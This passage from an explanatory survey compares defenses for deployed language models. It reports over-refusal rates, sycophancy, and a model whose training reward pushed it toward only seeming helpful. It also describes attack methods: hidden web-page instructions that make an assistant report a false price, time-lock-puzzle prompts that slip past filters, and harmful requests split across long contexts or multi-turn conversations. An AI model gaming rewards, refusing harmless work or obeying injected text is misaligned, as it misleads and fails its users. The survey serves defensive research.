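These figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. They measure the search for an attack, not the price of a finished one. Experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some of the models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so "none found" applies only to those it ran.

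FAR.AI tested whole deployed systems, which combine classifiers with the model's own training to refuse, so the comparison can't show how much of the protection comes from checks. But it shows that strong protection is possible with methods already in use, since every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defense. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows the risk of judging a product by a research paper. Google's published probes were for an earlier model and covered only requests involving cyber misuse, and it is unclear whether they were running on the system that FAR.AI tested.

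### Could a filter ever be good enough?

For some models, no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve. Suppose a prompt hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a tenth of the model's available computation to solve. The model can read the request, but a filter limited to a hundredth of the model's computation can't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

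More exactly, let G be any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. There is then an adversarial source G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ for which two things hold:

- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful answers.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while in use. The speed limit on the filter is reasonable, because a filter as capable as the model would be nearly as expensive, and someone would have to make sure the filter was safe too.

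The weak point is M′, because the theorem proves that such a model exists, not that Claude or Gemini is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have been exploited before, as in 2016, when thieves used one to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect prompt filter, but it doesn't show how often real filters fail.

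A filter on answers has more information than a filter on prompts, since it sees both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for answer filters, even those that run longer than the model. But in this proof they define harm by a hypothetical judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. That definition fits harms that appear only later, such as those of a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, better than it fits instructions for making a weapon. Another of their theorems covers filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it.

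They conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Some of the newer checks separate the two less than older ones. A probe uses the model's internals, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't cover it. In self-assessment, the model that had the conversation also judges it. 凤凰网 reports that this caught about 16% of violations with the smallest of four models and 96% with the largest. But neither design comes with a guarantee.

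### Limiting what the assistant can do

For an assistant that can send emails or spend money, a system can also limit actions without trying to detect malicious text. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 as a defense against prompt injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose the user asks her assistant to check the coat's price on the shop's page and pay the shop if the total is under $220:

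1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the web page. It writes a plan as a short program that gets the price, adds the tax, compares the total with $220 and pays the shop.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the page and returns a price. It has no tools, and it can't send instructions to the privileged model.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
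4. Before the payment, a policy written in advance checks the tool, the amount, the recipient and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Hidden text on the page can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never saw it. The text can only change the values that the quarantined model returns. If the policy requires the recipient to come from the user, the text can't redirect the payment either.

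But hidden text on the page can still make the quarantined model return a false price. If that price brings the total to $210, the program will accept it because it is under $220. The labels record where a number came from, not whether it is true. The protection also depends on well-written policies, and on the user's request and some of the tools being trustworthy.

CaMeL needs no access to the model's internals, so companies that rent a model can use it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why sandboxing the assistant and limiting it to a few approved services isn't enough. If email is one of those services, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. According to the paper, CaMeL also has a weakness: its plans are written in a form of Python, and the language's flexibility makes it harder to give strong guarantees about the flow of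 information.

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance". But *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as an undefended assistant on a sample of tasks.

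Strict limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to log in to a website. The site emails a code and tells the visitor to enter it on another page. The assistant has to follow that instruction to log in, but defenses against prompt injection discourage following outside instructions. Limits can also cause problems when the assistant discovers only partway through a task that it needs to search for a file.

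ToolFence makes the limits more flexible. A model that is given only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools writes a list of permissions, including which tools the assistant may use and where a recipient's name may come from. Ordinary code then checks each action against the list. If a permission is missing, a separate model can decide whether the task requires it. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 2.0 percentage points. The assistant took 1.63 times as long as it did with no defense. The model that grants extra permissions can be wrong, so the 0% result doesn't guarantee that ToolFence will stop every attack.

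Compare this with a filter that looks for malicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one called PIGuard on an assistant built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. It also reduced the success of a fixed set of attacks to 0%, from less than 10%. But the assistant's success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks adapted to the defense still succeeded 8.2% of the time. (Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injected instructions.)

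A classifier can check a model's actions without seeing outside text. In a passage quoted by mbgsec (2026), a security blog, Anthropic describes such a check for its programming assistant, Claude Code. The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not the results of earlier actions or Claude's explanations. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence its decisions. However, the classifier has less context for judging unusual but legitimate actions.

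### Blocking is seldom a repair

When a check stops an action, the user's task usually remains undone. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT is an exception. It extends CaMeL by testing the whole plan before any of it runs, against rules such as:

Always(payment ⇒ approval)

If the plan for the coat could reach the payment without the user's approval, the system finds the sequence of steps that breaks the rule and sends a description of it to the privileged model, with a request for a new plan. The model can then add the missing request for approval. To keep the analysis manageable, CaMeLoT includes some sequences that could never happen, so it may reject a safe plan.

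Another way to make a false alarm less disruptive is to send the request to a different model. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects requests to find or exploit software vulnerabilities and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the security company F5. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the change more than 99% of the time. It also caught some legitimate programming requests, though those users still get an answer. Over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, remains a common complaint. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic is trying to reduce false alarms on Fable 5 but will keep its generally aggressive approach. Steering, another alternative, changes how the model answers instead of stopping it.

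None of these classifiers would flag the wrong price of $210 for the coat, because the answer is polite and harmless. A system can catch it only with a check designed for that kind of error. Such checks work for sums, code that has tests, and facts in a trusted database. There is no comparable check for whether a user with little credit left should settle for coffee from an urn.

Even a good check works only on the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it didn't run those classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside companies, had access to these platforms.

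None of these checks come with downloaded weights, so a downloadable model's own resistance to attack matters more. F5 (2026) ranks models by both ability and resistance to attack. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in ability but scored 46.58 for security, against 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.3 had the lowest security score among the latest flagship models, 16.25, though its developer runs it on its own servers and could add any checks it chose.

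## What can be gained by altering how the model computes its answer?

A check can reject a price of $210 for the coat, but it can't make the model calculate the correct price, $201.60. An operator with access to the running model can intervene before it answers, by changing its activations, adding an adapter or having it reason for longer. None of these methods changes the trained weights, so the operator can strengthen, weaken or remove the fix between requests.

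### Removing what the user's history added

Sun and colleagues argue that a user's history can shift a model's activations away from the correct answer. Their method, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), is meant to undo this shift only when it does harm.

The first step is to find the layer that the history disturbs most. The researchers run the model with and without the history, on the same question followed by the same answer. At each layer they measure perplexity (PPL), which is low when the model expects the correct answer and high when it doesn't:

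Δ = |PPL_with − PPL_without| ÷ PPL_with

They calculate this for factual questions that the model gets wrong because of the history and for personal questions that it can answer only with the history, then choose the layer that ranks highest across both. In all three models they tested, this was a late layer, such as the 25th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Next they train a probe on that layer to predict whether the history is doing damage:

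p = σ(W · h′ + b)

Here h′ stands for the activations with the history included, W and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the activations resemble those on spoiled factual questions.

The last step is the correction. Let v be the shift that the history caused and τ a threshold. There are three versions:

- Hard: h_new = h′ − v if p ≥ τ; otherwise h_new = h′
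- Soft: h_new = h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s
- Mixed: h_new = h′ − v if p ≥ τ; otherwise h_new = h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s

The direction s points from the model's average state on personal questions to its average state on factual ones, calculated only from questions it answered correctly, and γ sets the strength. When p is below 0.5, the soft rule pushes in the opposite direction, so the model relies more on the history.

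In the invented example from earlier, the model answers $201.60 only when its value along the factual direction is above 2, and the history lowers that value from 3 to 1. The hard rule restores it to 3. Suppose γ is 3 and s is one unit long in the factual direction. If p is 0.9, the soft rule adds 1.2, which raises the value to 2.2, and the model gets the price right. If p is 0.7, the rule adds only 0.6, which raises the value to 1.6, and the model still answers $210.

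To test FPPS, Sun and colleagues built PFQABench, which has 1,000 questions tied to the histories of 500 users. Half are personal and half are factual. They used 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. These are the percentages of correct answers when ordinary retrieval supplied the history:

| Model | Questions | No correction | Hard | Soft | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 8.8 | 80.8 | 31.2 | 80.4 |
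| Llama-3.1-8B | Personal | 35.6 | 25.6 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | 40.4 | 80.8 | 43.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Personal | 35.6 | 31.6 | 35.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Factual | 30.0 | 80.8 | 32.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Personal | 38.8 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 36.0 |

Hard removal restores factual accuracy but lowers Llama's score on personal questions by 10 points, more than a quarter of its original score. The soft rule preserves the personal score but improves factual accuracy only slightly. The mixed rule achieves nearly all of the factual gain and lowers the personal score by at most 2.8 points.

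These large gains may not require steering. Subtracting v from h′ gives the state the model would have had without any history, so hard removal is close to switching memory off for that question. With Llama, hard removal scored exactly 80.8 under three of the four ways of supplying history, as we would expect if it mostly restored the model's ordinary answer (the Qwen scores varied more). A much simpler system could classify the question first and withhold the history when the question isn't about the user. A company that rents its model could use such a system too. Sun and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include one.

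The probe's task was also fairly easy. The personal questions came from one collection and the factual ones from two others, so the probe may have learned to tell trivia from questions about the user. PFQABench keeps personal and factual questions separate, but some questions need both kinds of information, such as when the user asks the price of the coat and the assistant remembers her staff discount.

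Replacing parts of the method with random ones did not consistently show which part matters more. For Llama with retrieval, the average of the two scores fell from 57.6 to 31.0 with a random probe, but only to 52.4 with a random steering direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random direction did more harm. The researchers searched for the best γ and τ separately for each model and each way of supplying history. They describe no separate set of questions for this tuning, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

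### An adapter made by subtraction

FPPS removes a shift that a particular user's history caused. Ordinary steering uses one direction for everyone:

h_new = h + αv

A common way to find v is to average the activations on harmful requests that the model refuses, then subtract the average on harmless requests that it answers. Adding v to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and α controls how much. But the same change applies to every token, including those in a conversation about a coat. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) points out that steering often damages unrelated abilities and does no better than a prompt.

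They wanted something more substantive than a tendency to refuse. They first used examples of harmful requests the model had resisted and jailbreaks that had succeeded, but the result worked poorly on jailbreaks not among those examples. They then dropped harmful requests and trained on documents about good conduct.

Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models. Most were stories about an AI character acting on its principles, and the rest were conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. Claude then wrote a matching set based on an invented handbook of careful work, which covered topics such as mistakes and spoiled work but not ethics. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one adapter on each set, starting from the same initial values.

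An adapter of this kind changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. In the main model, Qwen3.5-4B, each W has about 10.5 million entries, while B and A together have 26,624. With C for the constitution and K for the neutral control, the combined adapter is

ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

W_new = W + αΔW

The added component has about 426,000 parameters, in a model with 4.66 billion. Lowet and Kurzeja trained it on the pretrained checkpoint and then attached it, unchanged, to the post-trained assistant.

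Lowet and Kurzeja subtract the neutral adapter because training on synthetic documents does some harm whatever the documents are about. The neutral adapter alone raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak by about 40 points. Both adapters presumably learn the style of the documents, and subtraction cancels much of what they share. Applying the neutral adapter alone with its sign reversed also made the model easier to attack. This counts against the possibility that the neutral adapter had simply learned to refuse less, in which case subtracting it would amount to adding refusals.

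They built a steering version too. It adds a direction at each layer with a strength that depends on the current activations:

f(h) = max(0, w · h + b) × v

h_new = h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

This "gated" steering adds nothing at a token where both gates are closed.

### Adapters against system prompts

Lowet and Kurzeja compared these methods against two system prompts, one a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and the other a summary of Claude's constitution nearly 5,000 words long. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the undefended Qwen3.5-4B. Each figure is averaged over the attacks of that type, and those in the last two rows are also averaged over three training runs.

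| Defense | Success of four single-turn attacks | Success of two multi-turn attacks | Coding tests passed | Tool calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | −21.9 | −4.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Constitution prompt | −23.4 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| Ordinary refusal steering | −24.0 | −7.6 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Gated steering, control subtracted | −23.4 | −29.7 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| Adapter, control subtracted | −30.9 | −30.1 | −20.8 | −14.3 |

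On short attacks, a few sentences in the system prompt work about as well as gated steering and almost as well as the adapter, but their protection weakens as more text follows them. The researchers inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak. With enough of the book inserted, the prompted model did worse than the same model with the book and no system prompt. The adapter and both kinds of steering remained effective, probably because they act on every token, while a prompt shares the model's attention with everything that follows it.

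Lowet and Kurzeja placed their prompts only at the start. A reminder after the book might have restored some of the prompts' protection, as reminders did for several models in OffTopicEval.

In the multi-turn attacks, another model gradually steers the conversation toward a harmful goal and adapts when the target refuses. The adapter reduced the success rates of these attacks by an average of about 30 points, far more than the prompts did, but both attacks still succeeded most of the time. One attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to about 75%, and the other's fell from 95.0% to about 59%.

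The adapter also reduced a severe form of sycophancy. A judge scored how strongly the model reinforced a user's delusion in ten role-played scenarios. The undefended model scored 8.6 out of 10. The adapter lowered the score by about 4 points, and the prompts lowered it by less than 2. As a simulated email agent, the undefended model leaked embarrassing information in 39.3% of trials. The adapter nearly eliminated these leaks, the constitution prompt roughly halved them, and the safety prompt didn't help.

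### What the adapters cost

The undefended model passed 45.8% of the coding tests, so a loss of 20.8 points is almost half of its successes. Gated steering lowers the coding score much less, but it harms tool use nearly as much as the other method does. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fall by only a few points with either method.

The methods also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. These figures are averages, and results varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The run that gave the adapter its strongest protection against multi-turn attacks also raised refusals on one set of harmless questions by 34.6 points, from a starting rate of 5%. Some of the protection may therefore come from a general increase in refusals.

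An operator can choose a different point on this trade-off by changing α. At every strength tested, the adapter protected better against multi-turn attacks than ordinary refusal steering did at the same rate of wrong refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising α only when a monitor flags a conversation. Most programmers would then avoid the loss in coding performance, as long as the monitor doesn't flag their conversations.

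The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters, and the effects in the three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent than in Qwen. They didn't compare the adapters with training all of a model's weights on similar documents, and they expect adapters to add less to a model whose developer has already done such training.

### More time to think

Longer reasoning is an appealing defense because it usually makes answers better, whereas most defenses make them slightly worse. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested it on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models, by letting them reason for longer without any special training against the attacks.

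In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked stretch of text, which the attacker filled with examples designed to make it answer 42 or the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when a web page contained instructions to output "COMPROMISED", an attack similar to the coat shop's hidden text.

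A little reasoning occasionally left the model more vulnerable to attack than almost none. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, a model that barely reasoned couldn't follow the attacker's pattern, so attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then less often.

Forty human attackers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for a successful attack at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Of the prompts that succeeded at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

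More reasoning did little against attackers who could reword a request for dangerous or illicit help. The attacking model soon found a version with no obvious bad intent, for which a general answer seemed acceptable. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to unclear rules than to poor robustness. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule more reliably, but it doesn't reveal which answers the developer wanted to allow.

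Later work in 2025 added two conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models can also benefit, but only if attackers can't access the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps doesn't fully solve the problem, since attackers may extract them or exploit a model that calls tools while it reasons. The other condition concerns training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation adds most to models that are already robust, because they can still recognize and follow their instructions in attacked input. In its experiments, less robust models began to benefit when the attacks were weaker.

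### When thinking helps and when it doesn't

The best argument for longer reasoning in 2026 comes from requests whose harm isn't visible at first. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete fragments and scattered them through long passages from books. They then used a neutral question at the end to ask the model to describe the complete procedure. To refuse, the model had to combine the fragments and recognize that the result was harmful.

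When 64,000 tokens of text surrounded a harmful request, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the surrounding text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%, so high effort added almost nothing over medium. This is a generous definition of "safe", because it includes any response that doesn't completely fulfill the request.

The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests why more effort helps. With 16,000 tokens of text, the model wrote about 300 characters of reasoning at low effort, and in 72.7% of cases it assembled the request without recognizing it as harmful. At medium effort, it wrote about 1,900 characters and missed the harm in 21.7% of cases. Doubling the reasoning from there cut this to 13.0%, but 24% of responses were still unsafe.

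Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reached a much less encouraging result with four open reasoning models, including the same GPT-oss-20b. They gave the models 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using only its state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one refusal and one compliance at random, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

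This doesn't make the reasoning useless, since many requests are easy to judge at a glance. So Ri and colleagues also cut each piece of reasoning short at various points and had the model write eight final answers from there. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, then

Variance = 4q(1 − q)

is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. Some of the reasoning looked like a change of mind, with a sentence in favor of refusing followed by one in favor of helping. But 71% to 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

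Turning reasoning on or off left the usual decision the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the four became more willing to help with both, and GPT-oss-20b refused more of both.

Inserting safety text into a model's reasoning mostly made it refuse more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. One method, which begins the reasoning with a short safety reminder, cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The trade-off was better for Qwen3-8B. Its compliance with harmful requests fell by 18.7 points while its refusals of harmless ones rose by 7.5 points, though it still complied with 68.2% of the harmful requests.

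The two 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to, because they gave models different tasks. In Fu and colleagues' test, the model has to work out what it is being asked to do, and it may never find out if it stops reasoning early. In Ri and colleagues' study, the model can usually see the whole request and only has to judge whether to refuse it. Part of the disagreement may also come from what each study measured. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only on harmful requests, so some of their gain could be a general increase in refusals like the one Ri and colleagues found in GPT-oss-20b.

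The coat example requires working something out. These studies give much less reason to expect longer reasoning to help with the hot noodles or the hand-poured coffee, where the difficulty is deciding whether a preference should count.

### Correcting sycophancy during the reasoning

If a model's reasoning goes wrong partway through, a system could try to correct it there. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine a probe with steering to do this for sycophancy. They test it by adding a wrong hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the user saying they believe the answer is C.

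Whole pieces of reasoning were hard to classify because the sycophantic part might be a single sentence, such as one that accepts C because the user said so. The researchers had another model pick out such sentences and used them to build 2,000 sycophantic examples and 2,000 independent ones. They trained probes on the activations and took the difference between the two averages as a steering direction, d.

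While the model reasons, the system pauses after every few sentences and averages the activations over the most recent tokens. The probes turn this into a score between 0 and 1 at several layers. If the highest score passes a threshold, the system sets a new steering strength from the average score, m:

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) × m

h_new = h + αd

Here d points away from sycophancy. If the strength α can range from 0.2 to 1.0 and the average score is 0.75, α becomes 0.8 for the next stretch of reasoning. Applying that strength constantly might damage sound reasoning.

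The results are mixed. When models were given wrong hints, MONICA produced the highest share of correct answers in six of the nine combinations of three models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) and three question sets. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B got 56% right with MONICA and at most 38% with any of the four alternatives, which included fine-tuning and taking a vote among five answers. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-1.7B did worse with MONICA than with any of the alternatives.

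More correct answers didn't always mean less sycophancy. When the hint on the mathematics problems was a user's suggestion, MONICA produced the most correct answers, averaged over the three models, but models using it also chose the user's wrong answer most often, 13.7% of the time. Voting lowered that rate to 4.6% but required generating every answer five times.

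## How far does changing the training go?

Steering, adapters and longer reasoning leave the model's own weights unchanged. Training changes those weights, so the finished model behaves differently without extra text, a second model or an added network. Training was a large part of what Okite and colleagues meant when they wrote that making models robust would take a deeper intervention.

Training changes the model itself. But a developer can train on only a tiny fraction of the situations an assistant will meet, and the model may learn something narrower or broader than the developer intended. So the value of training depends on what carries over to cases outside the training data.

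### Personal details that shouldn't matter

Janus-7B was trained extensively to follow preferences, which is an obvious way to build a personalized assistant. On PERG, however, it ignored the relevant preference more often than Mistral-7B, the model it came from, an increase Okite and colleagues put at 8%. Janus-7B broke less often than Mistral-7B when given one relevant preference, but adding irrelevant preferences raised its breakage rate by 20%, while the rates of most other models barely changed.

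Okite and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning on preference data can't make a model robust. One pair of models is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the training could fail if its examples contain only preferences that the model should follow, because those examples wouldn't teach the model to ignore a preference.

Fang and colleagues' test, DRIFTLENS, measures how far an irrelevant personal detail changes a model's reasoning. They used training to try to reduce this effect in three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

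One method was DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Fang and colleagues put an irrelevant detail before each question, had other models write ten answers to the combined prompt, and had a judge model rate them. The better answer in each pair was as helpful as possible, wasn't distracted by the detail, and acknowledged that the detail was irrelevant. The worse one was less helpful and failed at least one of the other two conditions.

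The other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to how its reward R compares with the group's average μ and spread s:

Advantage = (R − μ) ÷ s

Here the reward was a score for following the required format, minus a measure of how far the answer's reasoning drifted from that of a good reference answer.

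| Model | Drift before training | Lowest drift with DPO | Lowest drift with GRPO | Undistracted answers, DPO | Undistracted answers, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 | 0.223 | 0.186 | +12.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.215 | +6.9 points | −15.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.204 | 0.224 | +3.3 points | +2.0 points |

The last two columns show human ratings, which conflict with the drift score for Phi-4-mini. GRPO lowered that model's measured drift more than DPO did, but raters found its answers much more distracted than before. Fang and colleagues suspect that the reward pushed it toward seeming helpful.

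The drift score has other weaknesses as a training target. Without the reward for formatting, Qwen3-4B's drift fell by at most 0.007, compared with up to 0.018 with it, so much of the improvement depended on teaching the model a tidy layout. The score also includes a model's ordinary variation from one run to the next. This variation makes up most of Qwen3-4B's score, since even news of a bereavement or a lost job raised drift by only 23%. A model could therefore score better by becoming more uniform in general.

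The side effects varied. The Gemma version with the least drift lost 5.3 points on a test of general knowledge and gained 5.9 on school mathematics. The Qwen version with the least drift passed a strict test of instruction-following 46.8% of the time, down from 52.9%. Raising the share of ordinary preference data in the mixture improved instruction-following but increased drift in the two larger models.

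Fang and colleagues' main results compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so they don't show whether training works better than adding a sentence to the system prompt. Their test also includes only details that the model should ignore. A model that had learned to disregard everything about the user would do very well on it, but would also ignore details that matter, such as the user being vegetarian when it recommends a meal.

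### Obeying the right instruction

A training set can guard against such shortcuts by including cases where the shortcut fails. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, did this at OpenAI for the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among instructions from different sources. Their order puts the system message first, then the developer, the user and text returned by tools. Suppose B is the set of replies that are still acceptable after the higher levels have had their say, and C is the set of replies that would satisfy the next instruction down. Then:

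B_new = B ∩ C, if some reply satisfies both

B_new = B, if none does

For example, the coat shop requires its assistant to show full working, and the user asks for an answer in Spanish and on one line. A Spanish answer can include full working, so the model should write in Spanish. If the working doesn't fit on one line, the model should ignore the one-line request. It should also ignore a hidden instruction on the shop's web page to quote $210, because that conflicts with the user's request for the real price.

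Training on such conflicts is difficult because people can disagree about how to resolve them, and a model in training can learn to fool an AI judge. Guo and colleagues avoided judges. Each of their tasks has a high-priority rule that a short program can check, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON or never revealing a PIN. Each task also has a blank for a conflicting, lower-priority message. The program checks only the high-priority rule, so the check stays valid whatever text fills the blank.

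During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, the model being trained, is told whether the rule was broken, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts GPT-5-Mini's weights. The second model's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because they have to work against a model that keeps improving.

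The tasks are easy apart from the conflict. If a task required counting thousands of words, the model could fail by miscounting and learn nothing about priority.

Some training tasks contain requests that look forbidden but aren't, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever it sees a password. In one task, the system message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model resolved slightly more conflicts correctly (95.7% against 94.1%). But its score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, which a developer who measured only resistance to attack would have missed.

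| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Protecting a password in the game TensorTrust (developer against user) | 76% | 91% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injection and rule conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests in TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
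| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

This is some of the best evidence that training can generalize beyond its examples. The model trained on examples about kiwis and PINs, then got much better at ignoring instructions planted in emails. With a written safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe behavior also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though no program could have graded such conversations during training. This drop requires the policy as well as the training, because the training mainly taught the model to follow its system prompt.

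The transfer was uneven, however, and conflicts between the system message and the developer didn't improve at all. The perfect score on prompt injection comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on the public test was only 3 points. Guo and colleagues call the losses in chat quality slight, but a company whose customers mostly ask about its products might not accept a loss of 5 or 6 points for protection it seldom needs.

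Determined attackers also succeeded against the trained version, though less often than against the original GPT-5-Mini. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack both models on the kinds of tasks used in training. Those who succeeded at a challenge shared a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts on the trained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). An attacking model trained specifically against the finished version had little success at first but gradually improved.

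IH-Challenge treats every broken rule as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight them differently. They use five levels, numbered from 0 to 4: the platform's rules, the developer's prompt, the user's saved settings, the user's message, and tool output. Each training pair has an answer that obeys the higher level i and one that obeys the lower level j. The loss is

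Loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ), where δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

Δ measures how far training has raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, β is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The margin δ sets how large the difference must be before the loss becomes small. For example, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when tool output would override the platform's rules, and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it would override the user's message.

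On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this scheme resolved more conflicts correctly than standard DPO, with half the over-refusal. But it uses its smallest margin for attacks like the one on the coat shop, in which a web page contradicts the user. That choice is defensible if the main concern is dangerous material, but it is a poor one for preventing wrong prices.

### Where trained models still fail

Current assistants have trouble with attacks of that kind. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models obeyed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but the user over tool output only 69.6% of the time. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first kind of conflict and 61.2% on the second, so doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

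The models resisted dangerous instructions more often than seemingly trivial ones. When text from a tool contained instructions to disclose information, they resisted 80.3% of the time. They resisted 49.8% of the time when the instructions were to change the language or format of the reply, and 45.4% of the time when the instructions were to misreport what the tool had found, as in the coat shop's hidden text. Perhaps developers concentrate their training on leaks and harmful actions, and that training doesn't carry over to instructions to report a false price.

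These failures aren't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in tool output, while Qwen3-235B resisted 5.4%. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and because it compares finished models, we can't use it to determine how much of the difference comes from training on conflicts.

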